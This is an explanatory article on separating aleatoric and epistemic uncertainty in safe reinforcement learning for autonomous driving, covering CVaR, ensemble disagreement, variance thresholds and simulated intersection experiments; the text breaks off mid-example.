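# Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving

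## Two kinds of uncertainty and the constraints on a driving agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trying them out and collecting rewards. Researchers have applied it to highway driving, lane merging and intersections. It is attractive for driving because nobody can list in advance every situation a vehicle will meet and write a rule for each. However, a trained agent normally outputs a decision without indicating how far to trust it.

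A driving agent can fail for two reasons. Traffic is partly random, which creates what statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, so a sound decision can still end badly. The agent may also have little basis for its decision because it faces a situation its training didn't cover, and this lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, who try to keep an agent within limits while it pursues reward, have begun to use estimates of both kinds of uncertainty to decide how tight those limits should be.

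### Rewards, returns and bad luck

At every time step the agent observes a state, for instance its own speed and the positions and speeds of the vehicles it can see. It chooses an action, such as braking or accelerating, and receives a reward, a number that its designers attach to what happened. The rule by which it goes from states to actions is its policy. A good policy looks past the next reward to the return, the discounted sum of all rewards from a given moment on:

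Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps from now adds about 7.7 to the return.

In the standard method, a neural network called the critic learns to predict the mean return of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The mean does not show how much returns vary. Suppose a truck receives +10 for crossing an intersection safely and −10 for a collision, and one crossing in ten ends in a collision. Ignoring discounting, the mean return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, although no single crossing returns 8. An agent that uses only the mean cannot distinguish this crossing from a manoeuvre that always returns 8.

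In distributional reinforcement learning, the critic predicts the return distribution Z, which gives the probabilities of all the returns that can follow an action, instead of only their mean. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) applies this to simulated intersections with a critic that learns the distribution through its quantiles. With the whole distribution, the agent can rank actions by something other than the mean.

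The usual choice is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At level α it is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀ᵅ F⁻¹(τ) dτ

Here F⁻¹ is the quantile function, so F⁻¹(0.1) is the return that marks off the worst tenth of outcomes. At α = 1 the integral covers all outcomes, so CVaR is the mean and the agent is risk-neutral. A smaller α makes the agent more risk-averse. For the crossing above, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of collisions, so CVaR(0.1) is −10. The worst fifth is half collisions and half safe crossings, so CVaR(0.2) is 0, and CVaR(0.5) is 6.

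The effect on behaviour depends on the alternatives. If waiting for a clear view is worth 5, a risk-neutral truck crosses, because crossing is worth 8. A truck with α = 0.5 also crosses. For any α above 0.1, crossing is worth 10 − 2/α, which falls to 5 at α = 0.4, and below that level the truck waits. The traffic is the same in every case, and only the weight on bad outcomes differs.

### A car behind a building, a car that is too fast

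The return distribution describes how returns vary by chance, but it doesn't show whether the critic has estimated the probabilities correctly. A critic trained on a thousand crossings outputs a distribution that looks as precise as one from a critic trained on a million. The definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separate these two problems.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the scenario, and more training data does not remove it. For example, suppose an agent is driving a truck towards an intersection where a building hides the road to the left. No matter how many such intersections the agent has trained on, it can learn only how often a car appears, not whether one is coming this time.

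Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or incomplete learning, and more data can reduce it. Suppose the view is now open, but the approaching car is going faster than any car in the training runs. Nothing about the scene need be random, and a person who knew the car's speed and the truck's length could work out whether the gap is large enough. The trained critic will still produce a number, but it will be an extrapolation. A situation unlike those in the training data is called out-of-distribution.

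*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two examples. Someone about to toss a coin is unsure whether it will land heads or tails. Someone who knows no Swahili is just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle it. The paper also cites a self-driving car crash that Varshney and Alemzadeh had discussed in 2016. The crash killed the driver, the first such death in 130 million miles of testing. Varshney and Alemzadeh attributed the failure to extremely rare circumstances, and so to epistemic uncertainty.

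Researchers commonly estimate epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble of critics separately, from different random starting weights and on different samples of the agent's experience. The critics should make similar predictions where data is plentiful, but training does not make them agree where there is none. The variance between their predictions, called ensemble disagreement, therefore serves as the estimate. Hoel and colleagues, like several later groups, also add a fixed random network to each critic so that the predictions stay diverse away from the data.

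### The same total from two sources

A rule of probability, the law of total variance, connects the two quantities. Let Z be the return of an action and M the model of the world, about which the agent may be unsure. Then

Var(Z) = E[Var(Z|M)] + Var(E[Z|M])

The term E[Var(Z|M)] is aleatoric. It is the variance of returns under each model, averaged over the models. The term Var(E[Z|M]) is epistemic. It is the variance of the mean return across models. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) start from this identity in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, which studies a simulated vehicle at intersections without traffic lights. There, M is the dynamics of the environment. In an ensemble, each member represents one possible M.

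In the crossing example, the reward is +10 for success and −10 for a collision. An ensemble of three equally weighted critics evaluates two situations. In situation A, all three predict a 10% chance of collision. In situation B, two predict no chance of collision and the third predicts 30%.

| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of collision, by member | 10%, 10%, 10% | 0%, 0%, 30% |
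| Mean return, by member | 8, 8, 8 | 10, 10, 4 |
| Variance of return, by member | 36, 36, 36 | 0, 0, 84 |
| Mean of the variances (aleatoric) | 36 | 28 |
| Variance of the means (epistemic) | 0 | 8 |
| Total variance | 36 | 36 |

A member that predicts a 10% chance of collision has a mean of 8. A safe crossing is 2 away from that mean and a collision is 18 away, so the member's variance is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 324 = 36. In B, the three members' means are 10, 10 and 4. Their average is 8, and their squared distances from it are 4, 4 and 16, which average to 8. Both situations have mean 8 and total variance 36.

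The true aleatoric uncertainty in situation B is 0 if the two optimistic critics are right, because the crossing then involves no randomness, and 84 if the pessimistic critic is right. The estimate of 28 is wrong in either case. An agent that is unsure which critic is right is also unsure how random the road is, so the accuracy of its aleatoric estimate depends on the accuracy of the ensemble.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty makes no difference when an agent is forced to make a single decision based on expected return. Averaging the members of B gives the same chance of a collision as A, 10%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede to Bayesian decision theory that an agent that must choose now may not need to know the source of its uncertainty. They reply that agents can often postpone a decision or do something to learn more. For example, a truck can wait at the line,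 and its developers can go back to the simulator.

A and B also differ when a fleet makes the crossing 100 times. In A, about ten trucks crash, and the variance of the average return per crossing falls from 36 to 0.36. In B, the aleatoric 28 shrinks to 0.28 in the same way, but the epistemic 8 does not shrink, because the same unknown fact applies to every truck. The fleet in B will have either no collisions or about thirty, so a safety engineer would have good reason to treat it differently from the fleet in A.

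They respond differently to evidence as well. Treat the three critics as rival hypotheses and run five simulated crossings without a collision. By Bayes' rule the weight of the pessimistic critic in B falls from a third to about 8%, and the pooled chance of a collision from 10% to 2.3%. The same five crossings leave A where it was, since all three critics expected them equally. (Real critics learn by gradient steps and will not follow Bayes' rule this neatly.)

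So in A the truck can reduce the risk by slowing down, edging forward until it sees more, or keeping a larger gap, and someone has to decide how much residual risk is acceptable. In B it makes sense for the truck to hold back while its developers find out who is right. Permanent caution would be wasteful if the optimists are right, but if they are wrong, the crossing is three times as dangerous as the one in A.

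### What a constraint can limit

A constraint is any limit on what the agent may do, and the literature uses four main kinds.

A cost cap limits the expected sum of a safety cost, which is separate from the reward and counts collisions, near misses or rule violations. A fallback threshold switches control to a backup policy, a simple predefined behaviour such as stopping before the intersection, when estimated uncertainty is too high. An action bound rules out dangerous actions or moves a proposed action to the nearest safe one, for example by limiting acceleration. A required distance keeps the vehicle's margin to others above zero. Its usual form, the control barrier function, restricts how fast the margin may shrink. For example, if the margin may shrink by at most 20% per time step, a truck with 10 metres to spare must still have at least 8 at the next step.

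Whether a constraint distinguishes situations A and B depends on the quantity it limits. If each collision has a cost of 1, the expected cost is 0.1 in both situations, so a cap on the ensemble's average either admits both or rejects both. A cap of 0.15 on each member's prediction admits A but rejects B, because one critic predicts 0.3 for B.

Separate fallback thresholds for the two kinds of uncertainty can distinguish the situations. Hoel and colleagues let the agent act only if its aleatoric variance and its epistemic variance are each below a limit. With an aleatoric limit of 30 and an epistemic limit of 5, A fails the aleatoric test with a variance of 36, and B fails the epistemic test with a variance of 8. The truck stops in both cases, but the recorded reasons differ and call for different repairs.

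Published formulas do not always match the two terms of the law, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable. Hoel and colleagues compute the aleatoric part by averaging the members' quantiles and then taking the variance of the averaged distribution. In A this gives 36, as the law does. In B it gives 9.3 instead of 28, because averaging the quantiles turns the third critic's collision returns into a moderately low return of 3.3.

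Averaging can cause a similar error with CVaR. Li and colleagues train their policy to maximise the average of the critics' CVaR values. At α = 0.1 that average is −10 in A, where every critic predicts collisions in the worst tenth of outcomes. In B the values are 10, 10 and −10, with an average of 3.3, so B looks far safer than A by this criterion. Pooling the three distributions first gives a CVaR(0.1) of −10 in both cases. A risk-averse objective based on the average can therefore be too lenient where the critics disagree, so it needs another source of caution. Their framework provides this through a separate epistemic term, the standard deviation of the critics' CVaR values, which is 0 in A and about 9.4 in B.

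They criticize older safety filters because a fixed constraint intervenes as strongly against a well-founded decision as against a guess, which leads to early braking and needless yielding at busy intersections. They also object to simple fallback thresholds because someone has to set them by hand and they may not work in other scenarios. Both criticisms assume that an agent can distinguish between its two kinds of uncertainty.

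### Random to whom?

An old objection to the whole scheme is that the car behind the building is random only to the truck. A roadside camera on the far corner has the car in full view, and sending its picture to the truck would remove the uncertainty without changing the traffic.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, argue that the distinction depends on the modeller's judgement. Writing for engineers who calculate the reliability of structures and other systems, they say that modellers call an uncertainty epistemic if they see a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (the engineers' term for aleatoric) if they don't. Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree, and give the example of two groups of points that overlap when plotted along one measured feature. Adding a second feature separates the groups, and the apparently irreducible noise disappears.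 *JUCAL* (2026), on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classification, also notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, and *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the boundary between the two kinds a decision about where to stop refining an analysis.

However, according to Hüllermeier and Waegeman, extra inputs tend to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. When a truck first receives a camera feed, its critics have not been trained on camera input. Part of its aleatoric uncertainty has become epistemic, so training can now reduce it.

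Even with its own sensors, the truck can blur the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by moving, because edging forward two metres lets it see round the corner. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* discusses the same puzzle for a chatbot that can ask its user a follow-up question. One view is that the uncertainty is irreducible at this moment and the question leads to a new moment. Another is that it was reducible all along. For a driving agent, the definition by training data gives a workable answer. Edging forward changes the truck's state but does not reduce the critics' uncertainty about the old state, where the hidden car stays random.

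This also answers the broader objection. The split is relative to a model and a set of sensors, and an engineer who is about to release a truck already has both. With these fixed, the engineer can meaningfully ask whether more training would change the prediction at a blind corner, and the answer determines whether to collect more data or make the truck drive more slowly. Installing cameras would change the set-up, and the engineer would then have to redo the split. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen themselves treat the categories as useful in practice.

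In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the two terms are used for too many different quantities. "Aleatoric" alone can refer to the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the test data, the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, or the model's current estimate of that remaining uncertainty, which can be badly wrong. They propose starting from the decision and its loss, and defining uncertainty as the loss an agent expects when it takes the best action given its beliefs. With a squared-error loss, this is the variance. This matters for variance thresholds because squared error penalises outcomes that are better than expected as heavily as those that are worse, and few people would choose that loss for driving through an intersection. CVaR, which counts only the worst outcomes, is closer to what a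 passenger cares about.

The dispute is still open. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) reports that Sale and colleagues, also in 2026, defend the distinction and attribute its problems to the mathematics now in use. Engineers mostly still use both terms. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) regard accurate modelling of both kinds of uncertainty as critical for decisions, while acknowledging that the two often interact.

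Once the model is fixed, disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal a mistake that every member makes. Every member can make the same mistake if the network design is too simple for the traffic or the simulator leaves out cyclists. The three critics in situation A agree on 10%, but the true figure could be 40%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count an unsuitable class of models as a source of epistemic uncertainty. They say that this source is very difficult to capture and that in practice people mostly assume the class is suitable.

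The speeding car raises a further difficulty with the words "more data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a minimal case in which all training examples come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In another region, a single hidden bit fixes every label. Uncertainty about that bit is ignorance by any sensible standard. One example from the second region would remove it, but no number of examples from the first would reduce it.

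Real traffic is a milder case, since data on ordinary cars carry some information about fast ones, but a similar problem arises. If a truck has never encountered a speeding driver, another thousand hours of law-abiding traffic may barely reduce its uncertainty about such drivers, while a few simulated runs with fast cars could reduce it a great deal. Young also considers the case where the rare region appears occasionally in training. If a share η of the examples comes from that region, a data set of n examples does essentially nothing to reduce uncertainty there until n is around 1/η. For example, a simulator that produces one speeding car in 100,000 episodes will most likely produce none in the first 10,000. Epistemic uncertainty can therefore be reduced with data from the right region, but a developer has to know which region that is.

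Young also proves, for two idealised ways of training an ensemble, that disagreement between its members depends on the training procedure, not on the uncertainty itself. In one, the disagreement falls to zero while the uncertainty stays the same. In the other, it reflects the random starting weights, and a training setting determines its size. These theorems concern constructed prediction problems rather than driving, but they are reason enough to check whether any ensemble's members actually disagree when the fast car appears.

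## Random traffic at an occluded intersection

In a simulator, researchers can study aleatoric uncertainty almost in isolation. They decide how random the traffic is, and they can train an agent until more data no longer changes its policy. Hoel and colleagues did this in 2021 with a truck approaching an intersection where obstacles hide part of the crossing road.

### The truck and its rewards

The intersection is simulated in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. A 12-metre truck starts 200 metres south of the crossing, with a desired speed of 15 m/s, and must yield to cars from the east and west. Cars enter at random, on average one every ten seconds in the sparse scenario and one every two seconds in the dense one. Each car has a desired speed between 10 and 15 m/s and either drives straight on or turns right. The agent receives the position, speed and heading of every visible vehicle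 within 200 metres, but not the other drivers' intentions.

Every second, the agent chooses one of three actions. "Go" accelerates towards 15 m/s, "cruise" keeps the current speed, and "stop" brakes to stop at the stop line, or as hard as possible if the truck has already passed it. The truck can brake at no more than 3 m/s², so from full speed it needs 37.5 metres to stop. If a car appears when the truck is closer to the line than that, the truck cannot stop in time.

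The agent receives +10 for getting across and −10 for a collision. A near miss, within 2.5 metres lengthwise or 1 metre sideways, also gives −10, but the episode continues. Every other step has a reward of 0, so only the discount factor of 0.95 gives the agent a reason to hurry. Discounted to the start of the episode, the reward for getting across is about 4.4 after 16 seconds and about 2.9 after 24 seconds.

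Cars in SUMO normally brake for a truck that fails to yield, but Hoel and colleagues made them ignore it so that more collisions would occur and the policies would be easier to tell apart. The collision rates are therefore useful for comparing agents but are a poor estimate of how often such a truck would crash on a real road.

Each agent trained for 3,000,000 steps, by which point its policy had converged. Hoel and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and tested every agent on the same 1,000 episodes.

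### Learning quantiles from samples

The baseline was a deep Q-network (DQN), whose critic predicts only the mean return of each action. The distributional agent used an implicit quantile network (IQN). *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and tested it on Atari games. Earlier distributional critics either assigned probabilities to a fixed list of possible returns or predicted a fixed set of quantiles. An IQN instead takes a fraction τ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the return at that quantile, Z_τ(s, a). The network is "implicit" because it never lists the whole distribution, although feeding in enough values of τ recovers it.

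Training works on one remembered experience at a time: a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. The program draws 32 random fractions τ for the action taken and another 32 fractions τ′ for the best next action a*. For each of the 1,024 pairs it computes a temporal-difference error, which compares the old prediction with a target that includes the reward just received:

δ = r + γ Z_τ′(s′, a*) − Z_τ(s, a)

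A DQN computes a single error of this kind, between two means. The IQN moves each output towards its own quantile by weighting errors unequally. If the target lies above the prediction, the error has weight τ, and if it lies below, the weight is 1 − τ. At τ = 0.1, a target below the prediction pulls it nine times as hard as one above. The pulls balance at the 0.1-quantile, where nine times as many targets lie above the prediction as below it.

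The full formula, the quantile Huber loss, adds some smoothing:

ρ(δ) = |τ − 1{δ < 0}| · L(δ)/κ

The indicator 1{δ < 0} equals 1 for a negative error and 0 otherwise. L(δ) is ½δ² for errors up to κ in size and κ(|δ| − ½κ) for larger ones. The squared part keeps the gradient smooth near zero, and the linear part stops large errors from dominating. The smoothing makes the quantile estimates less exact, because the gradient of the squared part depends on the size of an error as well as its direction. Hoel and colleagues set κ = 10, as large as the rewards. For the earlier example of a crossing with a 10% chance of collision, the exact 0.2-quantile is +10, but the prediction that minimises the smoothed loss is about 5.6.

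To choose an action, a risk-neutral agent draws 32 fractions between 0 and 1, averages the corresponding quantiles for each action, and takes the action with the highest average. This average estimates the mean return. A risk-averse agent differs only in drawing the fractions between 0 and α, so its average estimates CVaR at level α.

Dabney and colleagues use the same cautious rule to choose the next action in the temporal-difference error, but still draw τ′ from the full range. The critic therefore learns the whole distribution of returns from cautious driving, and each α needs its own training run.

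### Sparse traffic

In sparse traffic, the DQN agent collided in 10.7% of test episodes and took an average of 15.9 seconds to cross. The risk-neutral IQN agent collided in 10.8% and took 15.8 seconds. Both had learned to drive through at full speed whenever they saw no car. The IQN agent trained at α = 0.5 slowed down before the hidden area so that it could stop if a car appeared. It collided in 0.1% of episodes and took an average of 24.0 seconds to cross.

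The DQN and the risk-neutral IQN behave alike, although only the IQN represents the risk of a collision. Hoel and colleagues plot the IQN's quantiles for a moment when the truck is driving at 15 m/s and a hidden car is approaching from the west. The IQN predicts negative returns for τ below about 0.1, so it has learned that the crossing might end in a collision. However, it averages the quantiles before it acts, which discards this information.

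A rough calculation shows why full speed maximises the mean, assuming every episode takes the average time, collisions happen at about the same moment as crossings, and there are no near misses. At the start, a safe crossing at full speed is worth 4.4 and a collision −4.4, so the full-speed policy, which collides in 10.8% of episodes, has a mean return of about 3.5. The cautious policy has a mean of about 2.9. Under this reward, saving eight seconds outweighs a collision in every nine or ten crossings. The order reverses for CVaR(0.5), where collisions weigh twice as much because they all fall in the worse half of episodes. CVaR(0.5) is about 2.5 for the full-speed policy and still about 2.9 for the cautious one.

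These policies differ because the two objectives assign different values to the same risk of a hidden car. More data would therefore not remove the difference, and neither would more training, since all the policies had converged.

A mathematical result also gives reason to expect two risk-neutral agents to match. In *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) compared two learners that receive exactly the same experience, one learning mean returns and the other return distributions. They proved that in many simple settings, such as a table with one entry per state and action, the mean of the learned distribution equals the learned mean after every update. If both agents choose by the mean, they always choose the same action. The proofs make the result in sparse traffic unsurprising, but they do not guarantee it because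 they do not extend to deep neural networks.

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) reports a second comparison, using simulated left turns and highway merges. Under training conditions, an agent that learned only mean returns had no collisions in 100 trials of each manoeuvre. D4PG, which learns a return distribution but acts on its mean, collided in 2% of left turns and 6% of merges. The paper's own method, which trains on CVaR, collided in 15% of left turns and 8% of merges at α = 1, and in none of either at α = 0.1. The smaller differences mean little with 100 trials, but the results give no evidence that learning a return distribution makes an agent safer when its objective uses only the mean.

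A developer could instead try to make a risk-neutral agent careful by raising the penalty for collisions. Tang and colleagues tried this first, using penalties such as −1,000 instead of −50, but the agents became so conservative that they often didn't attempt the manoeuvre. Hoel and colleagues add that rewards of very different sizes cause numerical problems that can disrupt training. CVaR changes the weight on bad outcomes without rescaling the rewards.

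### Dense traffic

In the dense scenario, cars arrive five times as often and the obstacles are farther from the intersection. The truck has to find a gap between cars it can mostly see, and much of the randomness comes from how their drivers behave.

The two risk-neutral agents no longer match here. The DQN agent collided in 4.0% of episodes with a crossing time of 31.7 seconds, and the IQN agent in 1.7% with 33.0 seconds. Both agents maximise the mean return, so a more cautious objective cannot explain the difference. The same rough calculation as before gives both a mean return of about 1.8. Since the two results score almost equally under the objective, small differences in what the networks learn could determine the collision rate.

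A common explanation for such differences is that a network learns better features of the scene when it must predict many quantiles. Dabney and colleagues tested a version of this idea on six Atari games. They expected an IQN with a single pair of fractions per update to perform about as well as a DQN, but in the long run it scored roughly three times as high. The cause of the advantage remains unclear.

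Hoel and colleagues then compared two ways of using the distribution. They either trained the agent with a lower α or gave the trained risk-neutral agent a backup policy, which takes over when the variance of the predicted returns for the agent's preferred action exceeds a threshold σₐ². The backup policy chooses "stop" if the truck can still halt before the intersection. If it can't, the policy follows the agent's choice, because stopping could leave the truck in the path of the cars.

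| Agent in dense traffic | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, no threshold | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Trained at α = 0.75 | 1.0% | 34.2 s |
| Trained at α = 0.5 | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| Trained at α = 0.25 | 0.4% | 40.6 s |
| Trained at α = 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| Risk-neutral, σₐ = 4 | 0.9% | 33.5 s |
| Risk-neutral, σₐ = 3 | 0.5% | 34.7 s |
| Risk-neutral, σₐ = 2 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| Risk-neutral, σₐ = 1 | 0.0% | 61.2 s |

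In this test, the threshold is safer for the same delay. Both methods reach a collision rate of 0.2%, but the threshold does so almost six seconds faster. A likely reason is that it adds knowledge the agent did not have to learn, namely that stopping at the line is safe here. The agent can drive at its normal pace most of the time and lose time only when it is uncertain. Avoiding the remaining collisions adds 22 seconds, as the last row shows. Even with no collisions in 1,000 test scenarios, the true collision rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%.

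In one example, a car approaching from the west has slowed down behind another car that turned off. Cars that intend to turn also slow down, so the agent predicts that this one will turn and rates "go" highest. The predicted distribution still contains a small chance of a collision, and its variance is 12.0. The truck therefore stops with a threshold of σₐ = 3, which allows a variance of up to 9, but goes with σₐ = 4, which allows up to 16.

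After training, developers can adjust the threshold σₐ in minutes, whereas changing α requires retraining, which took about 24 hours on a desktop computer. However, the threshold requires a backup policy that is safe whenever it takes over. Stopping is an obvious candidate at a stop line, but it could cause a crash on a motorway. CVaR training has the advantage there because it needs no backup policy.

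The value of σₐ also can't be read directly as a level of risk. Hoel and colleagues compute the variance from 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest at τ = 1/32. If these were exact, a collision with a probability below about 3% would lie below all of them and add nothing to the variance. The smoothed loss blurs the quantiles and pulls the lowest ones towards the bad outcome, so rarer collisions also affect the variance, by an amount that depends on κ. The variance also depends on the rewards, so a suitable threshold has to be found by testing.

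### Good surprises and bad ones

Because variance squares deviations from the mean, a variance threshold treats unusually high returns the same as unusually low ones. Suppose a truck at the stop line usually gets a return of 4 because it has to wait, but one time in ten a gap opens at once and the return is 9. At another intersection it usually gets 5, but one time in ten there is a near miss whose penalty cancels the reward for crossing, and the return is 0. Both cases have a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 2.25, so a threshold of σₐ = 1 rejects both and σₐ = 2 accepts both.

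CVaR(0.1) is 4 for the truck that may get lucky and 0 for the one that may have a near miss. But at α = 0.5 the difference disappears. CVaR is then 4 in both cases, because the worst half of the second distribution contains four times as many ordinary crossings as near misses.

Because of the lucky gap, a limit on variance can even favour a worse option. A guaranteed return of 4 has no variance and passes every threshold. Adding a one-in-ten chance of 9 can only help the truck, yet the strict threshold now stops it. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, propose six axioms for measures of risk in robotics, and the first excludes this behaviour. If one option does at least as well as another whatever happens, a robot must not rate it as riskier. CVaR satisfies all six axioms.

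A developer who wants to keep a measure of spread but count only the downside can use semi-variance, which averages the squared distance from the mean over outcomes below it. Semi-variance is about 0.2 for the lucky truck and 2.0 for the one with near misses. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine measures of spread, including semi-variance, as penalties during training. Variance-based penalties made policy updates unstable, while penalties based on CVaR gave consistent results. Hoel and colleagues' threshold avoids this instability because it uses variance only after training.

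CVaR ignores unexpectedly good returns only if the critic can represent a lopsided distribution. Tang and colleagues model returns with a symmetric normal distribution. CVaR then equals the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, so a chance of a quick crossing again counts against an action. An IQN can represent a lopsided distribution because it doesn't assume a particular shape.

In some fields, people want to penalize spread in both directions. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) notes that practitioners in manufacturing and process control still prefer variance because it corresponds to the process variability they already measure. A machined part can be too large or too small, but a truck that crosses safely and earlier than expected has no comparable defect.

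CVaR can also make an agent too cautious, because the agent learns nothing from the outcomes that CVaR ignores. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) warns of this after comparing objectives on two maze tasks, although on one of them CVaR succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 38% for the mean. Whether caution lowers performance, and by how much, depends on the task. In 2018, Dabney and colleagues found that training at α = 0.1 raised scores in two Atari games and lowered them in two others.

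### Ranking safety above speed

The truck's single return combines safety and time, so saved time can offset collisions. Lowering α gives collisions more weight but doesn't remove this trade-off. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) removes it by using an IQN that learns a separate return distribution for each of five objectives. The objectives are ranked in the order safety, risk (keeping clear of other vehicles), lane keeping, progress and comfort.

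The agent first compares its actions on safety alone and discards any that are worse than another by more than a tolerance ε. It compares the remaining actions on risk, then on each later objective in turn, and picks at random among those left. Without the tolerance, a negligible gain in safety would always outweigh real progress, and the vehicle might never move. The ranking of objectives also affects training, because the target for each objective is computed using only next actions that have passed the comparisons.

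The method was tested at intersections without traffic lights in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the agent works from camera and laser-scanner data. In the densest traffic, an ordinary IQN agent trained on a weighted sum of the objectives collided in 53.8% of runs and completed 43.4%. With the ranking and ε = 0.2, collisions fell to 35.3% and completed runs rose to 63.7%. The collision rates are far higher than in SUMO, but the task and sensors differ too much for a meaningful direct comparison. The gain depends on a strict tolerance, since at ε = 0.4 the ranked agent still collided in 51.2% of runs, hardly better than the ordinary one.

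Abouelazm and colleagues compare two actions on one objective with a measure they call quantile dominance. They normalise the quantiles and build an ideal distribution from the best value that any action offers at each quantile. An action's score is the negative of the average distance between its quantiles and this ideal. Because no action can exceed the ideal at any quantile, the average distance equals the mean of the ideal minus the mean of the action. The ideal cancels when one score is subtracted from another, leaving the difference between two mean returns. The agent is therefore risk-neutral within each objective, and the shape of the distributions matters only through the normalisation. They nevertheless present the measure as a comparison of whole distributions, in contrast to single statistics such as CVaR.

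This affects how to read their result for CVaR. When they replaced quantile dominance with CVaR at ε = 0.4, collisions in the densest traffic rose from 51.2% to 73.8%, the highest rate of any version. They attribute the failure to the information that CVaR discards, but a mean also discards information about the distribution. Other possible explanations are that estimates of the tail are noisier, or that the same tolerance is stricter for one measure than for the other. The result does not contradict the SUMO experiments, which used CVaR as the objective for a single combined return and not to rank separate returns.

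The improvement over the ordinary agent comes mainly from putting safety before time in the order of objectives. The tolerance on safety, ε, acts as a constraint, so an action may be worse than the safest one by at most ε, however much time it would save. For the truck in sparse traffic, a small enough ε would rule out passing the obstacle at full speed even if the agent considered only means, because time saved would count only in choosing among actions that met the safety constraint, and the eight seconds gained at full speed could not offset the lower safety.

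## Changing a trained agent's aversion to risk

Developers may want to change α often, for example so that a vehicle drives more carefully in rain, but every new value requires retraining. One shortcut is to train a single risk-neutral agent and lower α only when it chooses actions. The critic has already learned the whole return distribution, so the agent can use it to compute CVaR for any α.

*Addressing Inherent Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll, 2019) tests this shortcut at a simulated T-intersection. A car starts from rest and must turn into a road where the other vehicles have right of way. Every 0.2 seconds it chooses one of four accelerations between −3 and 5 m/s². It receives a reward of 100 for completing the turn, −1,000 for a collision and −5 for every step. In mixed traffic, a coin toss before each episode makes the other drivers either all passive or all aggressive. Aggressive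 drivers don't brake when the car is in their lane. The agent doesn't know the result of the toss, so this uncertainty is aleatoric.

Bernhard and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of four turns, with a critic that predicts 200 quantiles of the return. During training, the agents chose actions by the mean return. In the tests, the same agents chose actions either by the mean or by CVaR(0.7), a level found by a coarse search on the training episodes. Each agent had 10,000 test runs with each criterion.

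| Turn in mixed traffic | Collisions, mean | Collisions, CVaR(0.7) | Crossing time, mean | Crossing time, CVaR(0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, up to two vehicles | 2.90% | 1.64% | 3.57 s | 3.67 s |
| Left, up to two vehicles | 0.61% | 0.08% | 4.76 s | 4.84 s |
| Left, up to four vehicles | 2.06% | 1.08% | 5.34 s | 5.43 s |
| Right, with a platoon | 1.15% | 0.00% | 6.98 s | 10.83 s |
| Average | 1.68% | 0.70% | 5.16 s | 6.19 s |

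Collisions fell in every scenario, and the car became much slower only in the platoon scenario. In one episode, 1.2 seconds after the start, choosing the action by its mean led the car to accelerate at 5 m/s² and crash, while choosing by CVaR led it to accelerate at 2 m/s² and get through.

The shortcut also reduced collisions, from 2.10% to 1.18%, when all drivers were aggressive and therefore predictable. Bernhard and colleagues attribute the remaining spread in the predicted returns to incomplete learning, which makes it epistemic. CVaR can apparently guard against some of the critic's errors, provided they widen the predicted distribution.

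### Fear of a gamble the agent would refuse

Hoel and colleagues object that the reused return distribution comes from the risk-neutral policy. It describes what would happen if the agent took risks later on, which a cautious agent won't do. They demonstrate the problem using a two-state example. The payoffs below are illustrative and chosen to reproduce their thresholds.

In state 1, action 2 ends the episode with a payoff of 0, and action 1 leads to state 2. In state 2, action 1 pays 5 or −1 with equal chance, and action 2 pays 1 for certain. There is no discounting. For α above 0.5, the worst fraction α of the gamble's outcomes contains every −1 and some of the 5s, so

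CVaR(α) = [0.5 × (−1) + (α − 0.5) × 5] / α = 5 − 3/α

At α = 0.5 and below, CVaR is −1.

A risk-neutral agent values the gamble at 2, so it goes to state 2 and gambles. An agent retrained at α = 0.5 values the gamble at −1 and takes the guaranteed 1 instead. Its critic learns that state 2 is worth 1, so in state 1 the agent chooses action 1 and receives 1.

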